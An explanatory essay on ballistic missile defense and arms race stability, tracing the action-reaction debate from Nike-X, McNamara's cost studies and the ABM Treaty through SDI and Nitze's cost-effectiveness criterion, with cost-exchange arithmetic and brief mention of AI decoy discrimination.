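# AI-enabled missile defense and arms race stability, from SDI to Golden Dome

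## How missile defense can drive an arms race

Missile defense is the attempt to detect a missile in flight and destroy it before it reaches its target. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by an American Physical Society panel of physicists and engineers, finds that the United States has spent more than $400 billion in 2020 dollars on defenses against ballistic missiles since 1957. From 1972 to 2002, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed Washington and Moscow only limited defenses against long-range missiles. Presidents Ronald Reagan and Donald Trump both set out to build far larger defenses, Reagan through the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) of the 1980s and Trump through a program that began in January 2025 and is now called Golden Dome.

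Since the 1960s, critics of missile defense have made the action-reaction claim, which holds that defenses cause offensive buildups. They argue that if one side builds a shield, the other will build more or better missiles to get through it, and will win that contest because an extra missile costs less than the means of stopping it. Advances in AI have reopened the question, since software that tracks missiles better and identifies decoys faster might make interception cheaper. The claim depends on how missiles fly, what nuclear states fear, and how much interception costs.

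### A missile's flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range above 5,500 km. A flight of 11,000 km, roughly the distance from North Korea to Boston, takes about 40 minutes and has three phases.

The boost phase, when the rocket engines burn, lasts three to five minutes on current missiles. Infrared satellites detect the bright exhaust plume within a minute of launch. The missile still carries all its warheads and decoys, so one hit can stop them all. But according to the American Physical Society panel, an interceptor on land, at sea or in the air must typically start within about 500 km of the intercept point, fly at 5 km/s or more, and leave less than a minute after detection. Few launch sites deep inside a large country are within reach of such interceptors, so planners turn to interceptors in orbit. The time available is also shrinking. Wright (2026), in *Space-based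 Missile Defense*, puts the burn time of US and Russian solid-fuel missiles at about three minutes and cites Defense Department studies of boosters that would burn out in under one. A hit on the booster may also leave the warhead intact, and the warhead could then fall short of its target and perhaps hit someone else.

Many missiles carry several warheads aimed at different targets, an arrangement known as MIRV. After the engines stop, at burnout, a small upper stage called a bus usually releases the warheads one at a time. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) treat 100 seconds after burnout as the point by which most warheads have been released.

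The midcourse phase follows, in which the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The defender now has time for more than one shot and can use radar to predict the warhead's path, because only gravity acts on it. But space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon of aluminized plastic travels alongside the warhead for the whole coast. An attacker can make the balloon look much like the warhead to radar and infrared sensors, or can put the warhead itself inside a balloon. Specialists call the task of telling warheads from decoys discrimination. The interceptor's own sensor helps little because it detects the warhead and the objects around it only as points of light until a few seconds before impact. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only US system against ICBMs, works in this phase and has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

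The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at an altitude of around 100 km, and lasts about a minute or less. Air resistance strips away the light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors have to be based near the target they defend, so a terminal defense can protect a city or a command post but not a whole country.

### Why a partial shield alarms a rival

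Nuclear states want a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their forces in 1969, the accepted standard was that each should be able to survive a large attack and still respond with an overwhelmingly destructive one, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*. The damage from retaliation would then outweigh any gain from striking first.

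A defense that can stop 25 warheads hardly matters to a state that attacks with all 300 of its own, since 275 get through. But a state that expects to retaliate has to count what it would have left after a first strike. If that strike destroyed nine-tenths of its force, 30 warheads would remain, and the same defense would cut them to five. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, describes the fear among potential US adversaries that precise weapons would destroy most of their missiles on the ground and defenses would "mop up" the rest.

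China's position around 2000 was worse than the one in the example. It had about 20 single-warhead missiles able to reach the United States. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, described US plans for up to 100 interceptors at one site, assuming four shots per target. That would be enough to engage up to 25 targets, more than China's whole long-range force even before a first strike. The United States intended the system for states such as North Korea, and Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, thought it had little chance of working because any state able to build an ICBM could also build countermeasures. They still expected China to build up its forces, and they expected Russia, with a far larger force, to treat a small deployment as the first step toward a bigger one.

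According to the American Physical Society panel, long lead times explain why countries react even to a missile defense that probably does not work. A major weapon takes a decade or more to develop, and its designers want it to stay useful for at least another decade, so planners have to guess what the other side will field 20 years ahead. They tend to guess pessimistically. As a result, rivals start hedging against a defense as soon as the program begins, even though it gives decisive protection against nuclear missiles only when it is nearly perfect.

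Missile defense could undermine two kinds of stability. Arms race stability means that neither side gains enough from building more weapons to set off a buildup by the other. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) restates the argument that a large homeland defense threatens both, because rivals might build more weapons to offset it and, in a crisis, might feel pressed to strike first for fear that a protected United States would feel free to do so. Acton treats these as the same worry on different timescales. A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack can use them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, or spend years building more.

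Arms race stability and crisis stability can move in opposite directions. A state that responds to missile defense by putting missiles on trucks and submarines adds to the arms race, but those missiles are harder to destroy, so the state has less reason to launch early.

The official US view is that defenses make war less likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) summarizes the Pentagon's 2022 review, which argues that missile defense discourages small, coercive attacks by making an attacker doubt whether a strike would succeed. This is a reasonable argument about North Korea, but it does less to reassure Russia and China. The same review says the United States neither intends nor is able to defend against those two countries, but their planners have to prepare for what the system could become.

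### The price of one more warhead

Suppose the attacker adds one warhead. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to offset it, divided by what it cost the attacker:

R = n(1 + D)A · c_i / c_w

Here n is the number of interceptors the defender fires at each object, and D is the number of decoys per warhead that the defender cannot tell from the warhead. The lifetime cost of one interceptor is c_i, and the attacker's cost per added warhead is c_w. A is the absentee ratio, the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for each one within reach of a launch; for ground-based interceptors it is 1. When R is above 1, adding warheads costs the attacker less than countering them costs the defender. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to Reagan, made it a condition for deploying SDI that the defense be "cost-effective at the margin," which means R below 1.

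The value of n depends on the kill probability, k, which is the chance that one interceptor destroys the object it is fired at. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, a warhead survives n shots with probability (1 − k)^n. A defender who wants fewer than 10 percent of warheads to get through needs n = 4 at a kill probability of 0.5, because three shots leave 12.5 percent and four leave 6.25 percent. At 0.8, the defender needs n = 2, because one shot leaves 20 percent and two leave 4 percent. If each warhead travels with three decoys that the defender cannot rule out, there are four objects to shoot at. If an interceptor also costs the same as an added warhead, R for a ground-based defense is 4 × 4 = 16 at the lower kill probability and 2 × 4 = 8 at the higher.

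Both kill probabilities have some basis. Ground-based Midcourse Defense hit its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests from 1999 on, under conditions that the American Physical Society panel describes as scripted for success, and Wilkening reported that designers in the late 1990s expected 0.80 to 0.85. Kill probabilities can be lower in combat. Wilkening gives a range of 0.09 to 0.25, possibly lower, for the Patriot interceptors that the US Army fired at Iraqi missiles in 1991. At 0.25, the defender would need nine shots per object to keep leakage within 10 percent. Even 10 percent leakage is not a strict standard when the warheads are nuclear. If ten arrive and each has a 6.25 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is nearly 50 percent.

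The formula assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently, which favors the defender. In practice, every shot at a warhead can fail together if the radar loses the warhead, the computers classify it as a decoy, or the command network fails to pass on the tracking data. Wilkening therefore multiplies the chance of a kill by the chance that the defense tracks and correctly identifies the warhead. If the defense misses or misidentifies one warhead in eight, at least 12.5 percent will get through no matter how many interceptors it fires. Wilkening finds that to have a 0.8 probability of stopping all ten warheads in an attack, a defense needs a tracking probability of at least about 0.98, even with unlimited interceptors.

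Assuming equal unit costs also favors the defender. A 2012 National Academies study put the interceptors in Alaska and California at $71 million to $85 million each, compared with $54 million, excluding warheads, for the Trident II, a US submarine missile of similar complexity. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that US defensive missiles of all types cost roughly twice as much as offensive ones, which would double the earlier figures of 16 and 8 to 32 and 16. These are purchase prices, and lifetime cost also includes development and upkeep, usually over 20 years. The Pentagon's estimate for its next interceptor, $18 billion for 31 missiles, works out to more than half a billion dollars each, although the cost of building one more should exclude development money already spent. The attacker can also spread the price of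 one missile over several warheads.

For interceptors in orbit, the term that raises R most is the absentee ratio, the number deployed for each one within reach of a launch site. These interceptors aim to hit a missile before it releases anything, so D falls to nearly zero, apart from any dummy boosters launched alongside real ones. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so most of them are out of reach at any moment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026, as quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, that a constellation would need 7,800 interceptors to keep about 20 within reach of a launch site, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. That is an absentee ratio of about 390. With two shots per missile, R becomes 780 times the cost of an interceptor divided by the cost of an added missile. Even if an interceptor cost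 a hundredth as much as the missile, R would be about 8.

Stein and colleagues show that A depends on the interceptor's speed and the time it has to reach the missile, which is the missile's burn time minus the seconds the defender needs to detect the launch and commit a shot. An attacker can therefore raise A by shortening the burn. The size of the launch area also matters, because only the same few satellites can reach missiles fired together from one small region, while different satellites can reach missiles fired from far apart. Because drag pulls the satellites down, the defender must replace each one about every five years, while a ground-based interceptor can last 20 or more. AI affects the formula mainly through D and n, by sorting decoys from warheads and wasting fewer shots.

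A defense can be worthwhile even when R is high. The CSIS analysis argues that comparing missile prices leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects, which may be a $2 billion ship or, in the nuclear case, a city. That value is a good reason to fire an interceptor one already owns, but a weaker reason to expect the defense to hold, because the attacker can keep adding warheads, and the outcome then depends on how much each side will pay as well as on R. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, argues that the marginal-cost test presumes that the adversary knows the true ratio and trusts its knowledge, which often will not be the case. Uncertainty could lead a rival to give up the contest or to overbuild out of caution, and the formula does not predict which.

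### What would count as evidence

R measures how much a reaction would cost. Whether a particular state reacted is a historical question, and the record can suggest a reaction that never happened or obscure one that did. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the Cold War theorists who developed these concepts often misread how arms races work.

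Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a buildup follows the announcement of a defense and nothing else changed in between, that supports the action-reaction explanation. If engineers were already working on the new missile years earlier, that counts against it. But missiles take years to develop, so a state that expects a defense may start work before the announcement. An early start is therefore strong counter-evidence only if it came before any serious sign of the defense.

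The evidence that missile defense drove a buildup is strong when officials name the defense as their reason in minutes, budget requests or memoirs, especially ones not written for foreign readers. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a government that wants new missiles anyway has a strong incentive to blame its rival's defenses.

A weapon's design can show whether it was built to beat missile defenses when official statements leave this unclear. Decoys, radar-jamming chaff and warheads that swerve to avoid interceptors cost money and take up payload, and a state facing no missile defense would have little use for most of them. Multiple warheads are ambiguous evidence, because they swamp a defense but also let one missile strike several targets. Mobile missiles are also ambiguous, because they protect a force from attack on the ground whether or not the attacker has interceptors.

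The main alternative to missile defense as an explanation for arms buildups is fear of the other side's offensive weapons. Acton recounts that in early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike the previous summer. This helped push him to send missiles to Cuba. Worry about the survival of Soviet forces also appears to have fed a major buildup in long-range weapons, although the United States had no missile defense in place. Prestige, the interests of weapons bureaus and imitation can drive programs too. Acton judged in 2013 that nobody outside Beijing had enough information to weigh strategic against bureaucratic motives in China's buildup. A defense may also change the design of a state's missiles without changing their number, so the two effects need to be assessed separately.

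## The first anti-missile systems and the ABM Treaty, 1961–1983

In 1955 the US Army began work on Nike-Zeus, an interceptor meant to stop ballistic missiles over American cities. In 1959 it asked to build 120 batteries for $13 billion to $14 billion, but President Dwight Eisenhower declined to start production before the Army had tested the system. In 1961 the Army proposed defending 27 cities. Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, approved more development but no deployment, citing the system's limited effectiveness in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*.

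Nike-Zeus interceptors flew slowly, so they had to launch long before the atmosphere could strip away an attacker's light decoys. The radars turned mechanically and could follow few objects at a time, so a large attack could overwhelm them. Nike-X, its successor, which the Pentagon began developing in 1961 and 1962, addressed both problems. Its Sprint interceptor climbed to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so the defenders could hold fire until the decoys had fallen behind. Its phased-array radars steered their beams electronically, so they could follow more objects at once. In 1965 the Pentagon added Spartan, an interceptor that would attack warheads in space more than 400 nautical miles from its launcher. Sprint and Spartan both carried nuclear warheads, so they did not have to hit their targets directly.

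In December 1966, McNamara warned in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that telling warheads from decoys would always be an unsolved problem. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including those of the defense's own interceptors, could blind the radars. He worried less about building fast enough computers than about the software, because programmers would have to anticipate every kind of attack.

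### The 1964 cost study

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964) had already calculated what such a defense would cost if the Soviet Union responded to it. It assumed that an interceptor cost $1.25 million, including its warhead, and had a 0.8 chance of destroying the object it was fired at. Each defended area also needed a $400 million radar installation. A reliable Soviet missile cost $25 million and, when aimed at a defended city, carried a five-megaton warhead and ten other objects. The paper also assumed that the Soviet attacker knew exactly where the defenses were. It measured success by the share of U.S. manufacturing that would survive.

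Firing two interceptors at each of the 11 objects would cost $27.5 million, about the price of the missile. The analysts' figures for offsetting one more missile were much higher, starting at $80 million. Much of the difference came from the radars, which cost $12 billion in one example with 30 defended areas, compared with $4.9 billion for about 3,900 interceptors. The attacker could also target undefended cities, so the defender had to keep adding defended areas.

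The analysts then added a U.S. option to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos with Minuteman ICBMs, at $12 million per reliable missile. This worked best when the Soviet Union placed three missiles close enough together for one warhead to destroy them all. The table lists the cost of keeping different shares of industry intact, first with terminal defense alone and then with the full mix of defenses and silo strikes.

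| US industry surviving | Terminal defense alone: cost to offset one more missile | Ratio to a $25 million missile | Added US dollars per added Soviet dollar, with silo strikes, three missiles per aim point | The same, one missile per aim point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 60% | $140 million | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 70% | $260 million | 10.4 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 80% | $500 million | 20 | no figure | no figure |

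The bottom row is the likely source of the recurring claim that Pentagon analysts in the 1960s found a 20-to-1 cost advantage for the offense. That ratio does not appear in the study, but it follows from dividing $500 million by $25 million. It is the worst case in the study, for a defense meant to save four-fifths of industry without attacking any Soviet missiles on the ground. For a defense meant to save half of industry, the comparable ratio is about 3 to 1.

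The ratios of 0.9 are misleading in the other direction. They include only added spending, after the United States has paid to counter 250 Soviet missiles that it could not target, such as those on submarines. They also hold only if US missiles reach Soviet silos while those silos are still full. That could happen if the Soviet Union attacked military bases and held back the missiles meant for cities, or if the United States struck first. Soviet planners would have had to consider the possibility of a US first strike.

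The study also listed ways the Soviet Union could raise US costs: putting one missile at each aim point, building smaller missiles like Minuteman, and sending more missiles to sea. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had done all three, though Minuteman alone gave it enough reason to do so, with or without a US defense.

The same calculation was worse for a Soviet defense, which would have cost between $1.9 and $5.1 for each additional dollar the United States spent, depending on the share of industry saved. The Soviet Union built a defense around Moscow anyway, so an unfavorable ratio does not necessarily stop a government that wants a defense for other reasons.

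Glenn Kent, the Air Force general who led the Pentagon's work on limiting damage, recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) that a larger study in September 1964 put the cost ratio at 0.8 for keeping 70 percent of the population alive and 1.7 for 90 percent. Those figures converted Soviet costs at the official ruble exchange rate. Kent's team later decided that Soviet missiles cost about as much as American ones, which raised the ratios to about 2 and 6, and briefed McNamara on the higher figures. McNamara replied that the United States would probably lose such a race, and that critics would point out that 70 percent survival meant some 60 million dead. He instead proposed a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nationwide defenses. Kent was writing more than 40 years later, but McNamara made much the same case in his 1966 memo.

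### McNamara's argument

By then McNamara was under pressure to deploy. The Soviet Union was building its Moscow system, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to defend 25 cities, and Congress had added about $168 million in production money he had not requested. According to the Office of the Historian at the State Department, he told President Lyndon Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for opposing a full system but that deploying it would still be wrong. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, disagreed. It argued that if only the Soviet Union defended its cities, the United States would doubt its ability to retaliate and might back down in a confrontation, while a US defense would make both sides uncertain.

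McNamara's memo to Johnson compared two versions of Nike-X, one defending 25 cities for $9.9 billion and the other 50 cities for $19.4 billion. Without either, a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans. The smaller defense would cut that to 15 million and the larger to 10 million if the Soviet Union did nothing in response, but McNamara thought it would respond. Adding 200 mobile missiles to counter the smaller system would raise the death toll to 90 million, and adding 650 to counter the larger one would raise it to 75 million.

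McNamara expected a Soviet response because he thought Soviet leaders wanted the same ability to retaliate that he wanted for the United States. US policy was to keep a second-strike capability large enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a modern society, which he called assured destruction. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a less censored draft of the memo, sets the threshold at 20 to 30 percent of the population and half of industry. If Soviet planners had a similar standard, they would look at what their missiles could do after an American first strike. That retaliation would kill 80 million Americans without a US defense and 5 million with the larger defense.

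By the memo's cost figures, this argument depends on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack. If 22 million was enough, they could offset a US defense for a quarter of what it cost. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend $1.67 for each US dollar. McNamara's forecast that it would restore its retaliatory force therefore rested on Soviet determination as well as on cost. He added, however, that the estimates for Nike-X were probably 50 to 100 percent too low. If the true cost was double, offsetting the defense would be cheaper than building it at every level he considered.

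McNamara made the argument public in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon," in which a heavy US defense would push the Soviet Union to build enough missiles to cancel it (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967). He also announced a light defense against China, which had no ICBMs yet. His memo had estimated that 25 Chinese missiles might cause five million deaths and that such a system could prevent all of them.

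McNamara also warned that the light system would grow. The editorial *The Wrong Race* (1967) quotes him on the "mad momentum" of nuclear weapons and the pressure to turn the system against the Soviet Union. Time's *The Missing Card* reported some support for the decision as a bargaining move. A RAND Corporation expert called the system a card that Washington needed to hold, and Senator Mike Mansfield hoped it would lead to negotiations. The system did not grow as McNamara feared. In 1969 President Richard Nixon redirected the program, renamed Safeguard, toward protecting missile silos, and it survived in the Senate by one vote.

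### Wohlstetter's attack on the idea of a race

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, disputed the idea that American overestimates were driving an arms race in two articles for *Foreign Policy*, starting with *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* McNamara and his critics had both said that American officials overestimated the Soviet threat and then built too much in response. Wohlstetter checked this against the Pentagon's annual forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the 1960s. In 42 of 51 cases, the Soviet Union eventually deployed more than the top of the forecast range. He also argued that the United States was not racing, because its spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by roughly two-thirds since the early 1960s while Soviet spending rose.

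The New York Review of Books published a warning that Wohlstetter had it backwards, since the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the intelligence agencies' "worst case" over the previous 20 years. McNamara's 1966 memo helps explain how both could be right. The 1965 estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 200 to 250 of its new SS-11 missiles by mid-1968, and a year later the estimate was 320 to 400. The expected figure had been too low, but McNamara noted that the Soviet buildup was still within the "higher than expected" case, on which he had based the US program.

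Wohlstetter's evidence is strongest on the number of missiles. In 1967 the United States stopped adding ICBMs and submarine missiles. The Soviet Union kept building, and by 1971 it had more than 1,400 ICBMs, compared with the 800 to 1,100 forecast in 1966. The United States had no working missile defense in those years, although Soviet planners knew it was developing one. Harold Brown, McNamara's former research chief and by then defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) quote this line approvingly in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, and found no evidence in US policy since the late 1960s that American restraint produced Soviet restraint.

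Whether the United States was racing also depends on the measure. US spending and total explosive power both fell. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* puts the drop in stockpile megatonnage at 75 percent between 1960 and 1983, and attributes it mainly to better accuracy, which let smaller warheads do the same job. But the number of warheads on US missiles grew several-fold. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but thought the public had some reason to use it, since each superpower followed the other's weapons programs with almost desperate attention.

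### The Moscow system as a test

The Moscow system is evidence of how nuclear states reacted to an actual defense. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build 96 to 128 launchers for the system's nuclear-armed Galosh interceptor, but it finished 64. McNamara estimated that each launcher would cost at least $15 million. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 1966 judged that the system could handle a small attack by existing missiles but not a very heavy one.

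US war planners responded to the Moscow missile defense by aiming warheads at it. Using declassified documents, Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Robert Norris reported in *The Protection Paradox* (2004) that by 1968 the United States planned to use more than 100 Minuteman missiles against Soviet anti-missile facilities. Fred Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020) recounts that officials who reviewed the war plan around 1990 found that it assigned 69 warheads to a single radar site in a later version of the Moscow defense.

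The planners also targeted missile defenses that did not exist. In the 1960s US intelligence spotted about 40 sites near Tallinn, in Soviet-ruled Estonia, and could not tell whether they were meant to shoot down aircraft or missiles. Kent recalls that planners assumed each site had 15 interceptors and assigned five warheads to each site, 200 in all. Analysts in McNamara's office called this ridiculous, and the Air Force asked Kent to check it.

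Kent considered an attack of 1,000 warheads against 600 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying a warhead. If the attacker ignored the interceptors, 480 warheads would be lost and 520 would get through. Each warhead aimed at a defended site would either destroy the interceptors there or force the defenders to use one. If the attacker sent four warheads at each site, 160 in all, 696 of the rest would reach their targets. With five per site, 694 would. The planners were therefore about right, given their assumptions. But even the best plan used up about 300 warheads, so a planner who still wanted 1,000 to arrive would have a reason to ask for more. The Tallinn system turned out to be the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile.

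The Moscow system was a bigger problem for Britain, because it usually had only one or two submarines on patrol, each with 16 Polaris missiles, and wanted to be able to destroy Moscow on its own. Each missile released three warheads that fell close together, so one large nuclear explosion in space might have destroyed all three. The Chevaline upgrade, which entered service in 1982, hardened two of the warheads against the radiation from Soviet interceptors and replaced the third with a maneuvering carrier full of decoys, so the defenders would have faced a spread-out cloud of mostly harmless objects.

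Chevaline cost about £1 billion, against an early estimate of £175 million, and the government kept it secret from the public until 1980. It is the clearest reaction to a missile defense in the period, since decoys and hardening serve no other purpose. It also cut the number of British warheads per missile by a third, so the Moscow defense changed the design of the British force without making it larger. By McNamara's estimate, the 64 Moscow launchers would have cost about $1 billion, so Britain had to spend a similar sum or more to counter a modest defense, although exchange rates and 1970s inflation make the comparison loose. The idea that offense is always cheaper than defense fits a superpower with spare warheads much better than it fits Britain.

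### Did defenses cause MIRV?

The most important new weapon of the period was MIRV. The United States first tested it in 1968 and deployed it on the Minuteman III ICBM in 1970 and the Poseidon submarine missile in 1971. American officials usually explained it as an answer to Soviet defenses. The strongest evidence for that explanation is McNamara's memo to Johnson, a top secret document not meant for a foreign audience. It describes Poseidon and the three-warhead Minuteman III as a hedge against a full-scale Soviet missile defense and Soviet MIRVs. By 1966 the Pentagon had also spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other ways of getting past defenses, most of it before construction of the Moscow system began.

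Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), the main history of the program, gives the Soviet defense a smaller role in MIRV's development. Engineers already had upper stages that could release several satellites into different orbits, and replacing the satellites with warheads was an obvious step. The Air Force had a growing list of targets and a fixed number of missiles. McNamara's office liked MIRV because it gave the services more warheads without more missiles, which helped him limit the Minuteman force to 1,000. The Navy did want to get through defenses. Of these reasons for supporting MIRV, the Soviet defense was the easiest to give in public.

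The designs of the two missiles suggest different purposes. Poseidon usually carried about ten small warheads, which were too weak to threaten hardened silos but good for overwhelming interceptors. The Minuteman III carried three larger, more accurate warheads, which were better suited to attacking more targets. The United States also needed extra warheads less than the official explanation implied. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and that US forces on alert had more than 2,200 weapons of about that size. A Soviet defense would have had to stop more than four-fifths of them to put assured destruction in doubt.

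Soviet defenses probably brought MIRV forward and made it easier to fund, but they do not explain why the United States built as many warheads as it did. The best evidence is that the United States kept to its planned numbers after the threat of a Soviet defense went away. The 1966 memo projected 6,931 warheads on US ballistic missiles by 1976. In 1972 the Soviet Union agreed to limit its defenses, and the United States still ended up with about 7,000. I would expect a program that existed mainly to beat defenses to shrink after that agreement.

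It is harder to tell why the Soviet Union developed MIRVs. By 1974, according to a speech in the Congressional Record, it was testing four new ICBMs, three of them with MIRVs. The United States had by then agreed not to defend its territory against ballistic missiles. But Soviet leaders had approved the new ICBMs in 1969 and 1970, when the United States was building Safeguard and testing its own MIRVs, and either program could have been the reason.

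### The ABM Treaty and the growth of offensive forces

At a summit in 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected limits on missile defenses, which he considered morally better than offensive weapons. His government accepted limits in the ABM Treaty, which Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on May 26, 1972. The treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. The treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not easily guide interceptors. Either side could leave on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002.

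A protocol to the ABM Treaty, signed in July 1974, cut each country's allowance from two defense sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States chose the Minuteman field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, where Safeguard became fully operational in October 1975. The next day, the House of Representatives voted to shut it down, and the Army did so within months.

Nixon and Brezhnev also signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of ICBM and submarine missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. By common estimates, US strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to about 10,000 in 1983, and Soviet ones from about 2,500 to more than 8,000. Soviet ICBM launchers declined slightly over the same period, so nearly all the Soviet growth came from putting more warheads on each missile and from submarines.

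The arms buildup continued after the ABM Treaty limited defenses, although McNamara had argued in 1966 that such an agreement would spare both sides a costly competition. Supporters of the treaty can argue that the buildup would have been larger without it. McNamara's estimate that the Soviet Union would need 650 more missiles to offset a 50-city defense gives some idea of how much larger, but nobody can test it. A stronger argument is that the negotiators limited launchers while both countries were learning to put several warheads on each missile. The United States had said in 1972 that it might leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides failed to agree on fuller offensive limits within five years. They did not sign the SALT II treaty until 1979, and the US Senate never ratified it.

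The growth does not refute the action-reaction claim either, because buildups can have other causes. One was the fear that accurate MIRVs would destroy missiles in their silos, which gave each side a reason to add warheads even if the other had no defense. Trachtenberg and colleagues mainly attack a different idea, that the Soviet Union would match American restraint, and the record of the 1970s supports them on that point. The record is weaker evidence of how the Soviet Union would have responded to a large American defense, because the United States never built one.

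Two official studies that Trachtenberg and colleagues cite suggest a middle position. A Pentagon history of the strategic competition from 1945 to 1972 found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected both action-reaction cycles and a fixed Soviet plan as general explanations. A 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but built so many weapons mainly because its defense industry needed steady production. Chevaline and the targeting of the Moscow system fit the finding about technology. The industry's need for steady production would explain why Soviet factories kept turning out missiles through the 1970s, when there was no American missile defense to overcome.

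## The SDI program, its cost test and the dispute over its software

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The ABM Treaty still barred a nationwide defense. In 1984 the Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research. Its planners had a more modest goal than Reagan's. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in *SDI* (1988) that the SDIO had never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield against an unlimited Soviet attack. *Future SDI (Strategic Defense Initiative) decision making*, a study project from about 1988, records the complaint that the program had moved from protecting the population to strengthening deterrence.

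### What SDI planned to build

The SDIO planned to build the defense in three phases. In the first phase, hundreds of satellites would each carry about ten small rockets, which would ram Soviet missiles during boost or soon after burnout. Thousands of ground-based interceptors would then attack the remaining warheads late in midcourse. The Army had shown in June 1984 that such an interceptor could hit a dummy warhead in space.

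The second phase would add 50 to 100 tracking satellites, plus radars and interceptors to stop warheads as they re-entered the atmosphere. It might also include particle accelerators in orbit to distinguish warheads from decoys. These would fire hydrogen atoms at each object, and a heavy warhead would give off more neutrons and gamma rays than a light balloon decoy. The defense would need 100 or more accelerators and perhaps several hundred satellites to detect the radiation.

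In the third phase, lasers on the ground would bounce beams off mirrors in orbit to burn through rising missiles. The SDIO also studied an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, though the weapon looked more useful against satellites than against missiles.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the first phase might be in place between 1995 and 2000 on very optimistic assumptions, and the third between 2005 and 2015. The SDIO put the cost of the first phase at $75 billion to $150 billion. Contractors priced designs similar to the second phase in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and the third phase was too vague to price.

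The first phase would have stopped between a few Soviet warheads and a modest fraction of them. The SDIO argued that it could still protect many military targets by choosing which ones to defend. In an example where 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, 500 targets face one warhead each and the other 500 face three each. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at randomly chosen warheads, about 312 targets survive. If it first defends the targets facing one warhead, then uses three interceptors each to defend 166 of the others, 666 survive. This strategy works for missile silos and command posts, but a city is not saved if the defense stops only half the warheads aimed at it. The defender must also be able to tell warheads from decoys.

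### Nitze's three tests

In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, Paul Nitze said that any SDI defense had to be effective, survivable and cost-effective at the margin before it could be deployed. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, traces the speech to a plan Nitze had drafted two months earlier for talks with the Soviet Union. Under the plan, both countries would make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons over ten years, then gradually shift to non-nuclear defenses, and eventually give up nuclear weapons.

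The three tests followed from that plan. Countries that gave up missiles would be relying on their defenses, so the defenses had to work. They also had to be survivable, because if they were fragile, each side might gain in a crisis by attacking the other's satellites first. On cost, Nitze argued in a passage Costlow quotes that if adding defense cost more than adding offense, the Soviet Union would build more missiles and countermeasures instead of shifting its effort to defense. He therefore accepted the logic of the action-reaction claim but treated the cost ratio as something engineers might be able to change.

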